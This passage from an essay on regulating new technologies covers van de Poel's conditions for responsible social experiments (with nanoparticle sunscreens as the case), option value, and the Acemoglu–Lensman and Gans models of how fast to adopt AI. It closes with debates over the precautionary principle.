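Lock-in is severe entrenchment. To avoid it, developers can keep alternatives in production and build factories that are easy to convert. The sunscreen paper describes production units that could switch to another particle size, crystal type or coating, or to a different metal oxide.

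Such measures may not be enough, because people can become committed to a technology before anyone has built much of it. *Reversible Experiments* (Bergen, 2015) examines American plans between 1944 and 1987 for geological disposal, the burial of highly radioactive waste in deep, stable rock. It finds that commitments in research programmes, regulations and policy locked in these plans even without a working repository. An assessor who counted only installed equipment would have missed this, so it is better to ask whether an authority that discovered a serious problem could reasonably change course.

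The sunscreens probably met the resilience condition, taken from Wildavsky, because people could still use other filters, clothing and shade. A product that drove all its substitutes off the market would fail it.

### Expected benefit and assigned responsibility

A developer meets the benefit condition by naming a benefit to society and giving good reasons to expect it. Profit alone does not count. John Danaher, who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, calls this quite a shift, because companies now mostly launch whatever they expect to be profitable and leave later problems to liability law.

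The sunscreens easily pass. Ultraviolet light causes skin cancer, and some older chemical filters cause allergic reactions in sensitive people. Sunscreens with larger titanium dioxide particles leave a white film, which may put some people off using them. The film is especially noticeable on darker skin, according to *Optimizing Sunscreen Safety*.

But the condition is weak because it doesn't require comparing the benefits with the risks. Jacobs and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which the measured benefits should exceed the measured risks before the launch and regulators should repeat the comparison as evidence arrives. However, this rule counts an unmeasured hazard as zero, so the less a company tests, the better its product looks. The rule works only alongside a demanding version of the first condition that requires the company to do the tests.

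Responsibility is easier to check. For each task, from monitoring to stopping the experiment, a particular organisation should have accepted the job and have the money and authority to do it. Nobody seems to have been responsible for collecting results on the sunscreens. The EU regulated them as cosmetics and the United States as over-the-counter drugs, but neither treated their sale as an experiment.

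### A say for the people affected

People need to know that they are taking part in an experiment and that some of the effects are unknown. In 2010 no law required sunscreen labels to mention nanoparticles, and few manufacturers mentioned them, mainly because they expected customers to react badly. Since 2013 the EU has required cosmetic ingredient lists to mark nanomaterials with the word "nano". Buyers can learn from the label that a product contains nanomaterials, but not which effects are still unknown, so the rule only partly meets the need to inform them.

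Approval by a democratically legitimate body replaces each individual's agreement. A parliament cannot vote on every new ingredient, but it can delegate the decision to an agency that answers to it. That agency should know that it is approving an experiment, not certifying that a product is safe.

A majority may still approve an experiment whose burdens fall on a minority. Van de Poel relies on the remaining conditions to prevent this, starting with the subjects' influence over the experiment and their right to leave it. Subjects could, for example, have seats on the committee that reviews the monitoring data, and the organisers could be required to respond to objections. A public consultation held after the important decisions had been made would not be enough.

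Withdrawal is a real option only if people can leave without a heavy burden, which usually means that they can get a comparable product. Sunscreen users could buy other brands, but as Jacobs and colleagues point out, without labels they could not tell which ones were free of nanoparticles.

Some people cannot withdraw from such an experiment. Someone who never uses sunscreen may still swim in water that contains it, and someone who lives beside a reactor can escape the risk only by moving. When a hazard is collective, developers cannot fully meet this condition, so containment and democratic approval matter more.

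### Protection, fairness and compensation

Protecting vulnerable people requires identifying them first. For sunscreens, one obvious group was people with damaged skin. Studies available in 2010 suggested that diseased, injured or sunburnt skin might let nanoparticles through, and people with sunburn are likely to use sunscreen. Manufacturers could have met the condition by testing whether nanoparticles pass through damaged skin before launch or by warning people with damaged skin.

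The later evidence is fairly reassuring. The EU's Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety has accepted the particles as safe on healthy or sunburnt skin, and manufacturers may use titanium dioxide at concentrations up to 25 per cent, according to the review *Phototoxic or Photoprotective?*. However, *NanoTiO2 Sunscreen Does Not Prevent Systemic Oxidative Stress Caused by UV Radiation* (Pelclova, Navratil and colleagues, 2019) found that people do absorb a small amount. The favourable opinion doesn't show that the manufacturers had behaved responsibly, since people with sunburn had been using the product before anyone could tell them whether it was safe.

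Judging fairness requires identifying who benefits and who bears the hazard. Sunscreen users get the benefit along with the hazard, but factory workers may inhale the particles without benefiting much. Technologies can also shift power between groups, which makes their effects harder to compare than the health effects of a drug. Fairness may be the part of the framework that regulators are least prepared for. Robaey and Simons (2015), in *Responsible Management of Social Experiments*, compared existing policies for uncertain technologies with six values behind responsible experimentation and found justice lacking.

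Under the last condition, developers should avoid irreversible harm where possible and otherwise compensate people for it. Compensation requires money, for instance from an insurer or a fund, and a way for victims to show what harmed them. If monitoring cannot distinguish manufactured particles from natural ones, victims will find it very hard to prove the source of the harm and may go uncompensated even when the money is available.

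Bergen sets a stricter standard: people should be able to undo a technology's undesirable consequences. Geological disposal doesn't meet this standard well, because it isolates the waste without making it less radioactive. Current plans allow engineers to recover the waste for perhaps a century, but recovery becomes steadily harder as they seal the repository. People might find a way to make the waste harmless only after that period.

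### How many conditions may fail?

Van de Poel calls the conditions prima facie obligations, meaning that each one binds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. He opposes using them as a checklist, because a completed form can replace the public debate that the conditions are meant to inform. He also expects to revise them with experience, and the list has already changed from a 2011 version that had thirteen conditions.

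This leaves a decision-maker without a rule for when to stop. Danaher asks on Philosophical Disquisitions whether some conditions are essential and whether others can give way to social progress, and he thinks such questions will remain exceptionally difficult. In medical ethics, by contrast, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed eight principles for clinical research and held that each is necessary, except informed consent in some circumstances, so a trial that fails one is normally unacceptable. Van de Poel considered these principles too specific to medicine to use as his starting point.

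In their sunscreen study, Jacobs and colleagues found that the product failed every condition they applied, and they called its sale a morally unacceptable experiment. Yet they recommended filling the gaps in knowledge, monitoring, continuing review, safer design and new regulation rather than withdrawing the product. This had some merit, since people who gave up sunscreen would have faced a known cancer risk. But it is unclear what would justify stopping an experiment if failing every condition does not.

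Counting failed conditions will not settle the matter, partly because the conditions can conflict. For example, engineers might one day separate the longest-lived materials in nuclear waste and convert them into less hazardous ones. Bergen notes that this would do more than burial to undo the harm, but the plants would be so expensive that a country could become just as locked in to them.

It is more useful to ask whether a moral reason excuses each failure. Manufacturers left nanoparticles off their labels because they feared losing customers, which is not a moral reason. Preventing skin cancer is a moral reason, and it might excuse selling the sunscreen before scientists had finished long-term ecological studies.

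Some failures should not be excused, even for a good reason. The argument for experimenting is that people will notice mistakes and correct them. If nobody is monitoring the technology, or nobody can stop it, that argument fails, and expansion should halt until somebody can do both. If the harm could be severe, impossible to contain and irreversible, the experiment should not begin, because people would discover the mistake too late to correct it. An experiment also should not continue while it exposes vulnerable people to serious danger without protection. Developers can often fix other failures, such as poor labelling, while the experiment runs, if they have a deadline. Van de Poel does not rank his conditions this way. Under this ranking, sunscreen makers would have had to stop expanding sales until someone could track the particles, which is stricter than what Jacobs and colleagues recommended.

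The philosopher Martin Peterson doubts that the framework makes the decision any easier. According to van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), Peterson objects that the framework merely replaces the question of whether a technology is acceptable with the question of whether it is an acceptable experiment. Peterson criticized the framework again in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017). Other critics fear that the word "experiment" makes harm seem legitimate.

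The new question is still a moral one, but parts of it are much easier to answer. Nobody can know all of a technology's effects at launch, but anyone with access to the plans can check whether there is a monitoring system, who can halt sales and whether users have an alternative. Other parts, such as whether hazards are distributed fairly, still require some forecasting. There is also little practical experience with the approach. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press's summary of a textbook chapter, states that nobody has formally tested it in an institutional form.

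### Precaution within the experiment

Van de Poel presents experimentation as an alternative to anticipation, but three of his conditions are precautionary. One keeps a technology off the market until other means of learning about it have been exhausted. The other two, containment and deliberate scaling, restrict its use before anyone has proved harm. The OECD similarly describes the precautionary principle as a way of managing a technology's introduction, in which regulators learn from experiments and gradual expansion.

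In practice, the framework's caution depends largely on how regulators interpret "reasonable" in its first condition. Scientists can nearly always suggest another laboratory study, so a strict regulator could keep a product in testing for years, while a lenient one could allow its release after a few short trials. Both could say they were following van de Poel.

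## Comparing learning by waiting with learning by use

Learning by waiting comes from time, research and contained tests, without wide use of the technology. Learning by use, which economists usually call learning by doing, comes only from putting the technology into real use. Precaution relies mainly on the first, and experimentation on the second. A regulator who demands another laboratory study assumes that it will reveal enough to justify the delay, while one who approves a product early assumes that people will learn more by using it. Economists have built models that compare these assumptions.

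### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first made the case for waiting in work on land, not technology. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore afterwards, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year. They found that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison undervalues leaving the land alone if people will later learn more about what it is worth. The comparison omits option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

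Suppose a government can turn a wild valley into farmland now or later, but can never turn it back. In the later period the farms will be worth 60. The wild valley will be worth 100 if its plants prove useful in medicine and nothing if they do not, with an even chance of each. On average the wild valley is worth 50, so an analyst who has to decide today favours the farms.

Now suppose botanists will have finished studying the plants by the later period. A government that waits can keep the valley if the plants are useful and farm it if they are not. On average this is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80, which is 20 more than the farms alone. The option value is therefore 20, and the government should start farming at once only if the extra income from the early years exceeds that. In general, if *F* is the later value of the farms and *W* that of the wild valley,

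option value = E[max(*F*, *W*)] − max(E[*F*], E[*W*])

where E means the average over all the possible outcomes. Option value is never negative, because a government that learns nothing useful can still do what it would have done anyway.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, worked out a partly realistic case. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of maize in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to develop a cheaper crop. Under their assumptions, developing the land had an expected future benefit of $3.1 billion and preserving it only $0.8 billion, yet the option value was $328 million. Developers should have gone ahead at once only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

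This argument does not depend on a fear of risk, since the government in these examples cares only about averages, so it gives precaution a firmer basis than the minimax rule that Majone criticised. But Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision has option value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and that the information has value only if the decision-maker can still act on it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, concludes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

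Waiting can also do irreversible damage. In the OECD's example, a government that postpones cutting emissions avoids spending money it can never recover, but the warming that happens in the meantime may also be irreversible. Likewise, a regulator who holds back a safer substitute for a dangerous product leaves people exposed to the old one.

Option value is also not always large enough to change a decision. The OECD found few estimates from real cases. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value justified somewhat more conservation, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvement, though the survey had only 158 respondents.

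A decision-maker can choose partial development. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that loggers can take timber from a rainforest by helicopter and leave much of the forest standing. More generally, the reason to stay flexible is stronger when better information is coming, even though that information may show that the forest is worth less than people had thought.

All these calculations assume that what people learn does not depend on whether they develop the land, an assumption Fisher and Hanemann call very important. The assumption is reasonable for wild maize, because botanists study the plant, and clearing its habitat would teach them nothing about it. It is much less obviously reasonable for a new technology.

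### The Acemoglu and Lensman model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied the idea to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. They had generative AI in mind, but the model is general. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, a discovery they call a disaster. After a disaster, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality. Most sectors would then switch back to the old technology if they could, but some cannot.

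Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let *μ* be the probability that it is, given that it has not happened yet. If it is coming, it arrives at a constant rate *λ*, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years. As long as nothing happens, the probability changes each year by

*μ*′ = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of disaster (*μ* = 0.2) and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming (*λ* = 0.05). A first year without a disaster lowers *μ* by about 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points. If a disaster is coming, there is about a 37 per cent chance that it will take longer than 20 years to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster therefore lower *μ* to 8.4 per cent but do not rule one out.

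A sector should adopt the new technology when

current gain > *μλ* × *η* × (lost output + lasting net damage)

Here *μλ* is the chance of a disaster in the coming year and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The last bracket is the value of everything the old technology would have produced from then on, plus the value of the lasting damage, minus what the new technology still produces. The gain grows as the new technology improves, and the chance of disaster falls as years pass without one. Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where damage would be smallest, and speed up later.

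To illustrate this, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that half the sectors could not switch back and that yearly damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. They discounted the future at 4 per cent a year and let the old technology grow at 2 per cent. For the new technology they tried growth rates of 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. Full adoption then took about 40 years at the lower rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Their formula gives these paths:

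| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Share of sectors adopting, 2.6% growth | Share of sectors adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The version published in *AER: Insights*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), keeps all these inputs and both results. It also corrects a condition for when adoption accelerates, which the working paper had reversed.

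### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In the table, the technology that grows faster spreads more slowly after the early years. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it also makes the damage grow faster. Suppose a sector is stuck with damage that starts at 1 a year, grows at the same rate as the technology, and is discounted at 4 per cent. If the technology grows at 2.6 per cent, the total is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, the total is 1/(0.04 − 0.038) = 500, about seven times as much.

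Faster growth also makes the loss from delay smaller relative to the harm a bad technology could do. If most of the benefits lie far in the future, losing a few early years matters little, whereas being stuck with a harmful technology would spoil all the later ones. But a fast-growing technology also overtakes the old one sooner, and in the first couple of decades this effect is stronger, so a few low-risk sectors should adopt it earlier.

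The result depends on the damage being large. In the 2024 version, Acemoglu and Lensman show that it reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. In those sectors, even a technology that turns out to be harmful is eventually worth having, and faster growth justifies faster adoption. Their illustration excludes such sectors because it sets the lowest damage equal to output. The model therefore doesn't show that rapid progress is in itself a reason for caution. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that if the size of the damage is unknown, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even when the average damage is small.

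In this model, unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore would correct both problems, but a regulator would need to know a lot about each sector to set it. A single tax for all sectors can slow adoption without changing the order. To change the order, regulators could temporarily bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors, which is one kind of regulatory sandbox.

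The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the assumptions. If the average wait for a disaster is 5 years instead of 20, full adoption at the lower growth rate takes about 21 years, because years without a disaster are then stronger evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so a sector loses nothing by waiting at first. If it started 50 per cent better, 12 per cent of sectors should adopt it immediately and all of them within about 29 years. The initial 20 per cent is a guess. They took a median estimate of about 10 per cent from a survey of AI experts and doubled it, but the survey question was about existential risk, which is a much worse outcome than damage of a few times a sector's output.

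A more basic difficulty is that the model includes no research or tests from which people could learn in the early years. At the lower growth rate, no sector uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave deliberate experimentation, in which a few sectors adopt early so that everyone can learn, to future work.

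### Gans's reply

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. Waiting makes sense if harm can show up in a laboratory. If it shows up only in use, regulators learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and the evidence sooner.

Gans thinks many of the harms people expect from AI are of the second kind. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary published by the journal *Economic Policy*, these harms include misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Laboratory tests work well when the thing tested behaves much the same outside the laboratory, as a drug or a building material usually does. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response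 to it. In a draft of the paper, Gans (2024) gives the example of generative AI in schools. A short test might find that it makes homework harder to assess and students less motivated, but miss the new ways of learning that develop over several years. A test can also understate harm, for example if a social media algorithm looks harmless at first but changes how people behave once everyone is using it.

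The sunscreen and neonicotinoid cases support both learning by use and learning by waiting. Skin tests could not have revealed that sunscreen would damage roofs, but trials in selected fields taught researchers a great deal about neonicotinoids without requiring farmers everywhere to use them.

### A worked example

Gans's model has two periods. A technology brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage *d*. Before the first period, the decision-maker thinks the technology is harmful with probability *μ*. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of one unit in the second period. Suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9.

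Without learning, adoption is worth *b* − *μd* = 1 − 4*μ* in each period, which is positive only if *μ* is below 0.25.

Now let people learn by use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of full adoption, *x*. At half of full use they have an even chance of finding out, and at full use they are certain to. If they see no harm, the probability falls to

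*μ*₂ = *μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*]

A pessimistic decision-maker might start with a probability of harm of *μ* = 0.35. If half of full use produced no sign of harm, that probability would fall to about 0.21, low enough to continue. If full use produced no sign of harm, it would fall to zero.

**If adoption is reversible.** At *μ* = 0.35, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. In the second period, there is a 65 per cent chance that the technology has proved harmless and continues to bring a benefit of 1. Otherwise people withdraw it and get 0. The total is

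1 − 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.185

Never adopting is worth 0, so trying the technology is right, although it would not be without the chance to learn. In general, full adoption is worth *b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*. Setting this to zero gives the highest probability of harm at which a trial is worthwhile:

*μ* = (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*) = 1.9 / 4.9 ≈ 0.39

Gans's 2024 draft has *d* − *δb* in the denominator, which would put the limit at about 0.61. That cannot be right, because at *μ* = 0.5 a trial is worth 1 − 2 + 0.45 = −0.55.

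**If adoption is irreversible**, full adoption now at *μ* = 0.35 loses 0.4 in the first period and the same again in the second, because nobody can withdraw the technology. The total is 1.9 × (−0.4) = −0.76. Adopting any smaller amount also loses, so the best choice is not to adopt at all.

Partial adoption can be best when the probability of harm is lower. If a planner adopts a share *x* now and goes on to full adoption unless harm appears, the total value is

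(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *μd*) + *δμ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)

The last term is the value of learning. A trial of size *x* reveals harm with probability *x*, but the discovery helps only the share 1 − *x* that is not yet committed. A very small trial reveals little, and a very large one leaves little to save. The best share is

*x* = ½ + (*b* − *μd*) / [2*δμ*(*d* − *b*)]

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and gives a positive total. At *μ* = 0.2, for instance, it is 69 per cent. This formula differs from the one in the 2024 draft, which also puts the upper limit for partial adoption at about 0.33. The limit is really about 0.29, because above that the planner does better by never adopting. The best choices for the first period are therefore as follows.

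| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt partly |
| 0.25 to 0.29 | Do not adopt | Adopt fully | Adopt partly |
| 0.29 to 0.39 | Do not adopt | Adopt fully | Do not adopt |
| Above 0.39 | Do not adopt | Do not adopt | Do not adopt |

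When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimist more careful and can make a mild pessimist bolder. In the example, a decision-maker facing irreversible adoption should stay out once the chance of harm exceeds 29 per cent, even though waiting will never provide evidence. *Economic Policy* therefore overstates the case when it says in its summary that, if a pause teaches nothing, there is no option but to push forward unless people are "really worried".

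### How large a trial has to be

Awkwardly, small trials are not worth running in the model. With reversible adoption and *μ* = 0.35, a trial at less than 38 per cent of full use cannot change the decision, because even a clean result leaves the probability of harm above 0.25. A trial at 38 to about 66 per cent can change the decision, but only larger trials are worth running.

This follows from Gans's assumption that the chance of finding harm rises in proportion to use. For many technologies it probably rises faster at first, since a hazard that would appear in ten towns may well appear in one. Suppose a tenth of full use were enough to reveal any harm for certain. At *μ* = 0.35, the loss from the trial would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, and the trial's total value would rise from 0.185 to 0.545. Even if the adopted tenth could never be reversed, the trial would be worth 0.45. The case for accelerating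 adoption is thus much weaker than the case for trying the technology somewhere. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments with AI while people can still limit the damage, and for ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

Another option is to reduce the damage. Gans suggests investing in social security, education, cybersecurity and trusted sources of information before harm appears. If such measures cut *d* from 4 to 2, adoption at *μ* = 0.35 would be worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 in the first period, which would justify it without further evidence. Learning would also be worth less, because there would be less damage to avoid.

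People learn from a trial only about the technology they are trying. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares two competing technologies, either of which may be harmful. If everyone uses the first, the harm from the second remains as uncertain as before. A regulator who bans the first after finding harm may therefore push people towards the second, which nobody has tested in use.

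### When a laboratory test is good enough

A decision-maker who can run a laboratory test has a third choice, which is to keep the technology out during the first period and adopt it in the second if the test finds nothing. Let *c* be the chance that the test catches harm if the technology is harmful. Waiting is then worth

*δ*[*b* − *μd* + *cμ*(*d* − *b*)] = 0.9 × (−0.4 + 1.05*c*)

at *μ* = 0.35. For a perfect test this comes to 0.585, far better than the 0.185 from trying the technology in use. The two are equal when *c* is about 0.58. Above that, waiting for the test beats reversible adoption. Below it, trying the technology is better, because the test would miss too much.

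If adoption is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even when the test is much less reliable. Trying the technology is no longer worthwhile, so waiting only has to be better than never adopting, which it is when *c* exceeds 0.4/1.05, or about 0.38. A mediocre laboratory test can therefore be a good reason to delay a technology if its adoption can't be undone, but a poor one if a company could recall it next month.

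The result also depends on the length of the trial relative to the period afterwards. Gans's two periods have almost equal weight, but a trial may take one year and inform decisions for decades. If the later period has a weight of 9 instead of 0.9, the highest probability of harm at which a reversible trial is worthwhile rises from 0.39 to 10/13, or about 0.77. At *μ* = 0.35, the laboratory test would have to catch harm about 96 per cent of the time to be worth waiting for, because any harm it missed would continue through every year of the long second period. This considerably strengthens the case for experimenting, provided that the harm appears during the short trial and people can withdraw the technology.

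In practice a regulator can use both methods. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), for example, would have the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted test, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. The thresholds in the example are still useful because they show which facts matter. Someone who wants a delay should say what the planned research could detect and how reliably. Someone who wants a release should explain how quickly harm would appear and who could reverse it.

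### What the models leave out

Like ordinary cost-benefit analysis, these models leave out harms that nobody has thought of. The OECD argues that its approach can still work when probabilities are unknown, because waiting may reveal them, but it leaves open how far the approach extends. Waiting and use may also reveal outcomes that nobody had imagined, but a planner who compares only their chances of detecting known harms will leave such discoveries out of the comparison.

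Extinction also does not fit these models. Both measure damage in the same units as output, so enough extra production can make up for any loss, and both let society continue after the damage occurs. In Gans's reversible case, people learn in the first period that the technology is harmful and do better in the second. If the harm killed everyone, there would be no second period in which to use what the trial revealed. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge the problem of units and refer readers to work by Charles Jones, in which the decision to use AI despite a risk of extinction depends heavily on how risk-averse people are and whether the satisfaction they get from consumption has an upper limit.

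The models also add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In the worked example, a trial worth 0.185 might bring its benefit of 1 to a company's customers and its damage of 4 to people living near the factory. The total would be the same whether or not the company compensated those neighbours. Van de Poel's conditions on consent, fairness and compensation concern who gains and who loses, so a positive total cannot satisfy them. Acemoglu and Lensman's tax makes companies take account of the damage but does not compensate the victims.

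Finally, both models treat silence as evidence of safety. Economists summarise this as "no news is good news", and it is true only to the extent that harm would have made news. Suppose full use in the first period reveals harm with probability *s* instead of for certain. At *μ* = 0.35, reversible adoption is then worth

0.185 − 0.945(1 − *s*)

which is positive only if *s* is above about 0.80. If the trial has a one in four chance of missing the harm, it is no longer worth running, because people will too often continue with a harmful technology in the belief that it is safe.

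A period without observed harm should not change the estimated probability of harm if the harm could not have appeared yet, or if nobody was looking for it, as with BSE. With CFCs, each year without observed harm before 1974 would have lowered *μ* in Acemoglu and Lensman's equation while the chemicals kept accumulating in the atmosphere.

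## Whether precaution paralyses decisions

Majone complained that precaution leads officials to bad decisions. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong version of the principle cannot lead them to any decision, because it forbids everything they could do.

### Sunstein's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

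1. The principle requires officials to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility.

2. Leaving a technology alone creates such a risk.

3. Restricting it also creates such a risk, and so does every measure in between.

4. The principle therefore forbids all the options, including doing nothing.

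The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Sunstein supports with two kinds of case. In the first, a restriction deprives people of something that would have protected them. Slow drug approval keeps badly tested medicines from patients, but also keeps good ones from people who need them. In the second, people turn to a dangerous substitute. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and when the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos in 1989, many of the likely replacements were also carcinogenic.

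In his arsenic example, the United States allowed 50 parts per billion in drinking water, and the Clinton administration wanted to cut the limit to 10. The stricter limit would have cost over $200 million and saved between 5 and 112 lives each year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers then dug wells with even worse water. Since both limits carry risks, officials who must avoid every possible risk can choose neither.

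Sunstein argues that many people think the precautionary principle tells them what to do because they see only some of the risks. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they tend to think of nature as harmless. They worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. They also dwell on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is, and they ignore a regulation's side effects. He urges regulators to consider all the risks at once but offers no replacement rule.

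The psychological argument is the weaker part of the case. It may explain why somebody favours a restriction, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and similar habits of thought can mislead people who favour a technology.

A supporter of strong precaution could also reply that the principle applies only to new activities, not to restrictions on them. Decision-makers could then tell what it requires. But the supporter would have to explain why a death from a withheld medicine matters less than a death from a medicine on sale. A health ministry would find this hard to explain because it is responsible for both patients.

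### Which versions the argument defeats

Sunstein criticises only strong versions of the precautionary principle. He calls weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration's, a truism, but one worth stating, since some people reject it. In a survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. He also finds the Commission's procedure generally sensible, because it requires officials to examine costs and benefits.

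He uses a classification by another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, for the versions between the extremes. The last column of the table below shows how the paralysis objection applies to each of Stewart's four versions.

| Version | What it tells officials | Effect of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Do not let scientific uncertainty rule out regulation | None, because it requires no particular measure |
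| Margin of safety | Keep an activity below the level at which scientists have found or predicted harm | Partial, because a strict limit can push people towards a worse substitute |
| Best available technology | Require the best technology for activities that might do substantial harm, unless their supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Partial, because the required technology may have dangers of its own |
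| Prohibitory | Ban such activities unless their supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Fatal wherever the ban might also do substantial harm |

The Wingspread Statement is vulnerable too, because the action it demands can itself threaten health or the environment.

### Wildavsky on resilience

Officials could find the side effects Sunstein describes if they looked. Aaron Wildavsky was more concerned with dangers nobody can predict. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means preventing specific predicted dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear.

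He reasoned that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever happen. Each precaution uses up money, skilled staff and attention, often to protect against only one danger. A filter that removes one pollutant from a chimney does nothing in an epidemic. Yet many of the dangers that do arrive are ones nobody predicted. To deal with them, people need general resources such as wealth and knowledge, which they build partly by trying new things and correcting their mistakes. A society that tries to prevent every harm it can foresee will therefore be less able to handle the harms it can't.

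This argument goes further than Sunstein's because it counts against even precautions with no identifiable side effect. But it gives little indication of how much a precaution reduces a country's general capacity. Restricting one insecticide barely reduces it in a rich country, while a rule that slowed down all new medicines might reduce it a good deal. Some precautions even add to resilience, for example by keeping alternative products in production.

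Resilience also requires time to recover. Because CFCs persist in the atmosphere, wealth and ingenuity could not quickly repair the ozone layer. Wildavsky himself accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it. Cases are harder when people can predict very little but have reason to think the damage would last.

### Narrowing the principle

The simplest way to avoid paralysis is to require more evidence of harm before the precautionary principle applies. If there is good evidence that a product is harmful but only a guess that restricting it would be, the principle supports restriction without contradicting itself. Regulators already work this way when they require reasonable grounds for concern.

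An evidence threshold reduces the number of conflicts but leaves some of the most important ones. Researchers have ample evidence that reactors can melt down and that coal smoke kills people, so both dangers pass the threshold. A threshold can also reward officials for not investigating risks. The Commission knew far more about neonicotinoids than about their substitutes. If nobody studies the substitutes, the evidence of their dangers will never reach the threshold. The same is true of harms that nobody has thought of.

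The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead limits the principle to a particular kind of situation. His *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) starts from maximin, which is Majone's minimax rule stated in terms of gains instead of losses. John Rawls had argued that maximin is reasonable only under three conditions, and Gardiner adopts them:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
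- The other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which keeps out catastrophes that somebody has merely imagined.

Majone's example fails this test. In his table, restricting the substance is certain to cause one death, while allowing it may cause none. Most people would care a good deal about saving that life, so the second condition does not hold and maximin does not apply. The principle also cannot forbid every option. If restriction could end in disaster, it does not guarantee an acceptable outcome, so the conditions are not met and the principle does not apply.

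That is coherent, but it does not help most regulators. Gardiner thought climate change might qualify. Insecticides and sunscreens would not, because farmers and sunbathers care a good deal about what they would lose. The word "realistic" also raises again the question of how much evidence is enough.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, offers a version for more ordinary decisions in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Officials first specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it they need and what precaution they will take. The precaution must then be proportionate, which for Steel involves tests of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the standard that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

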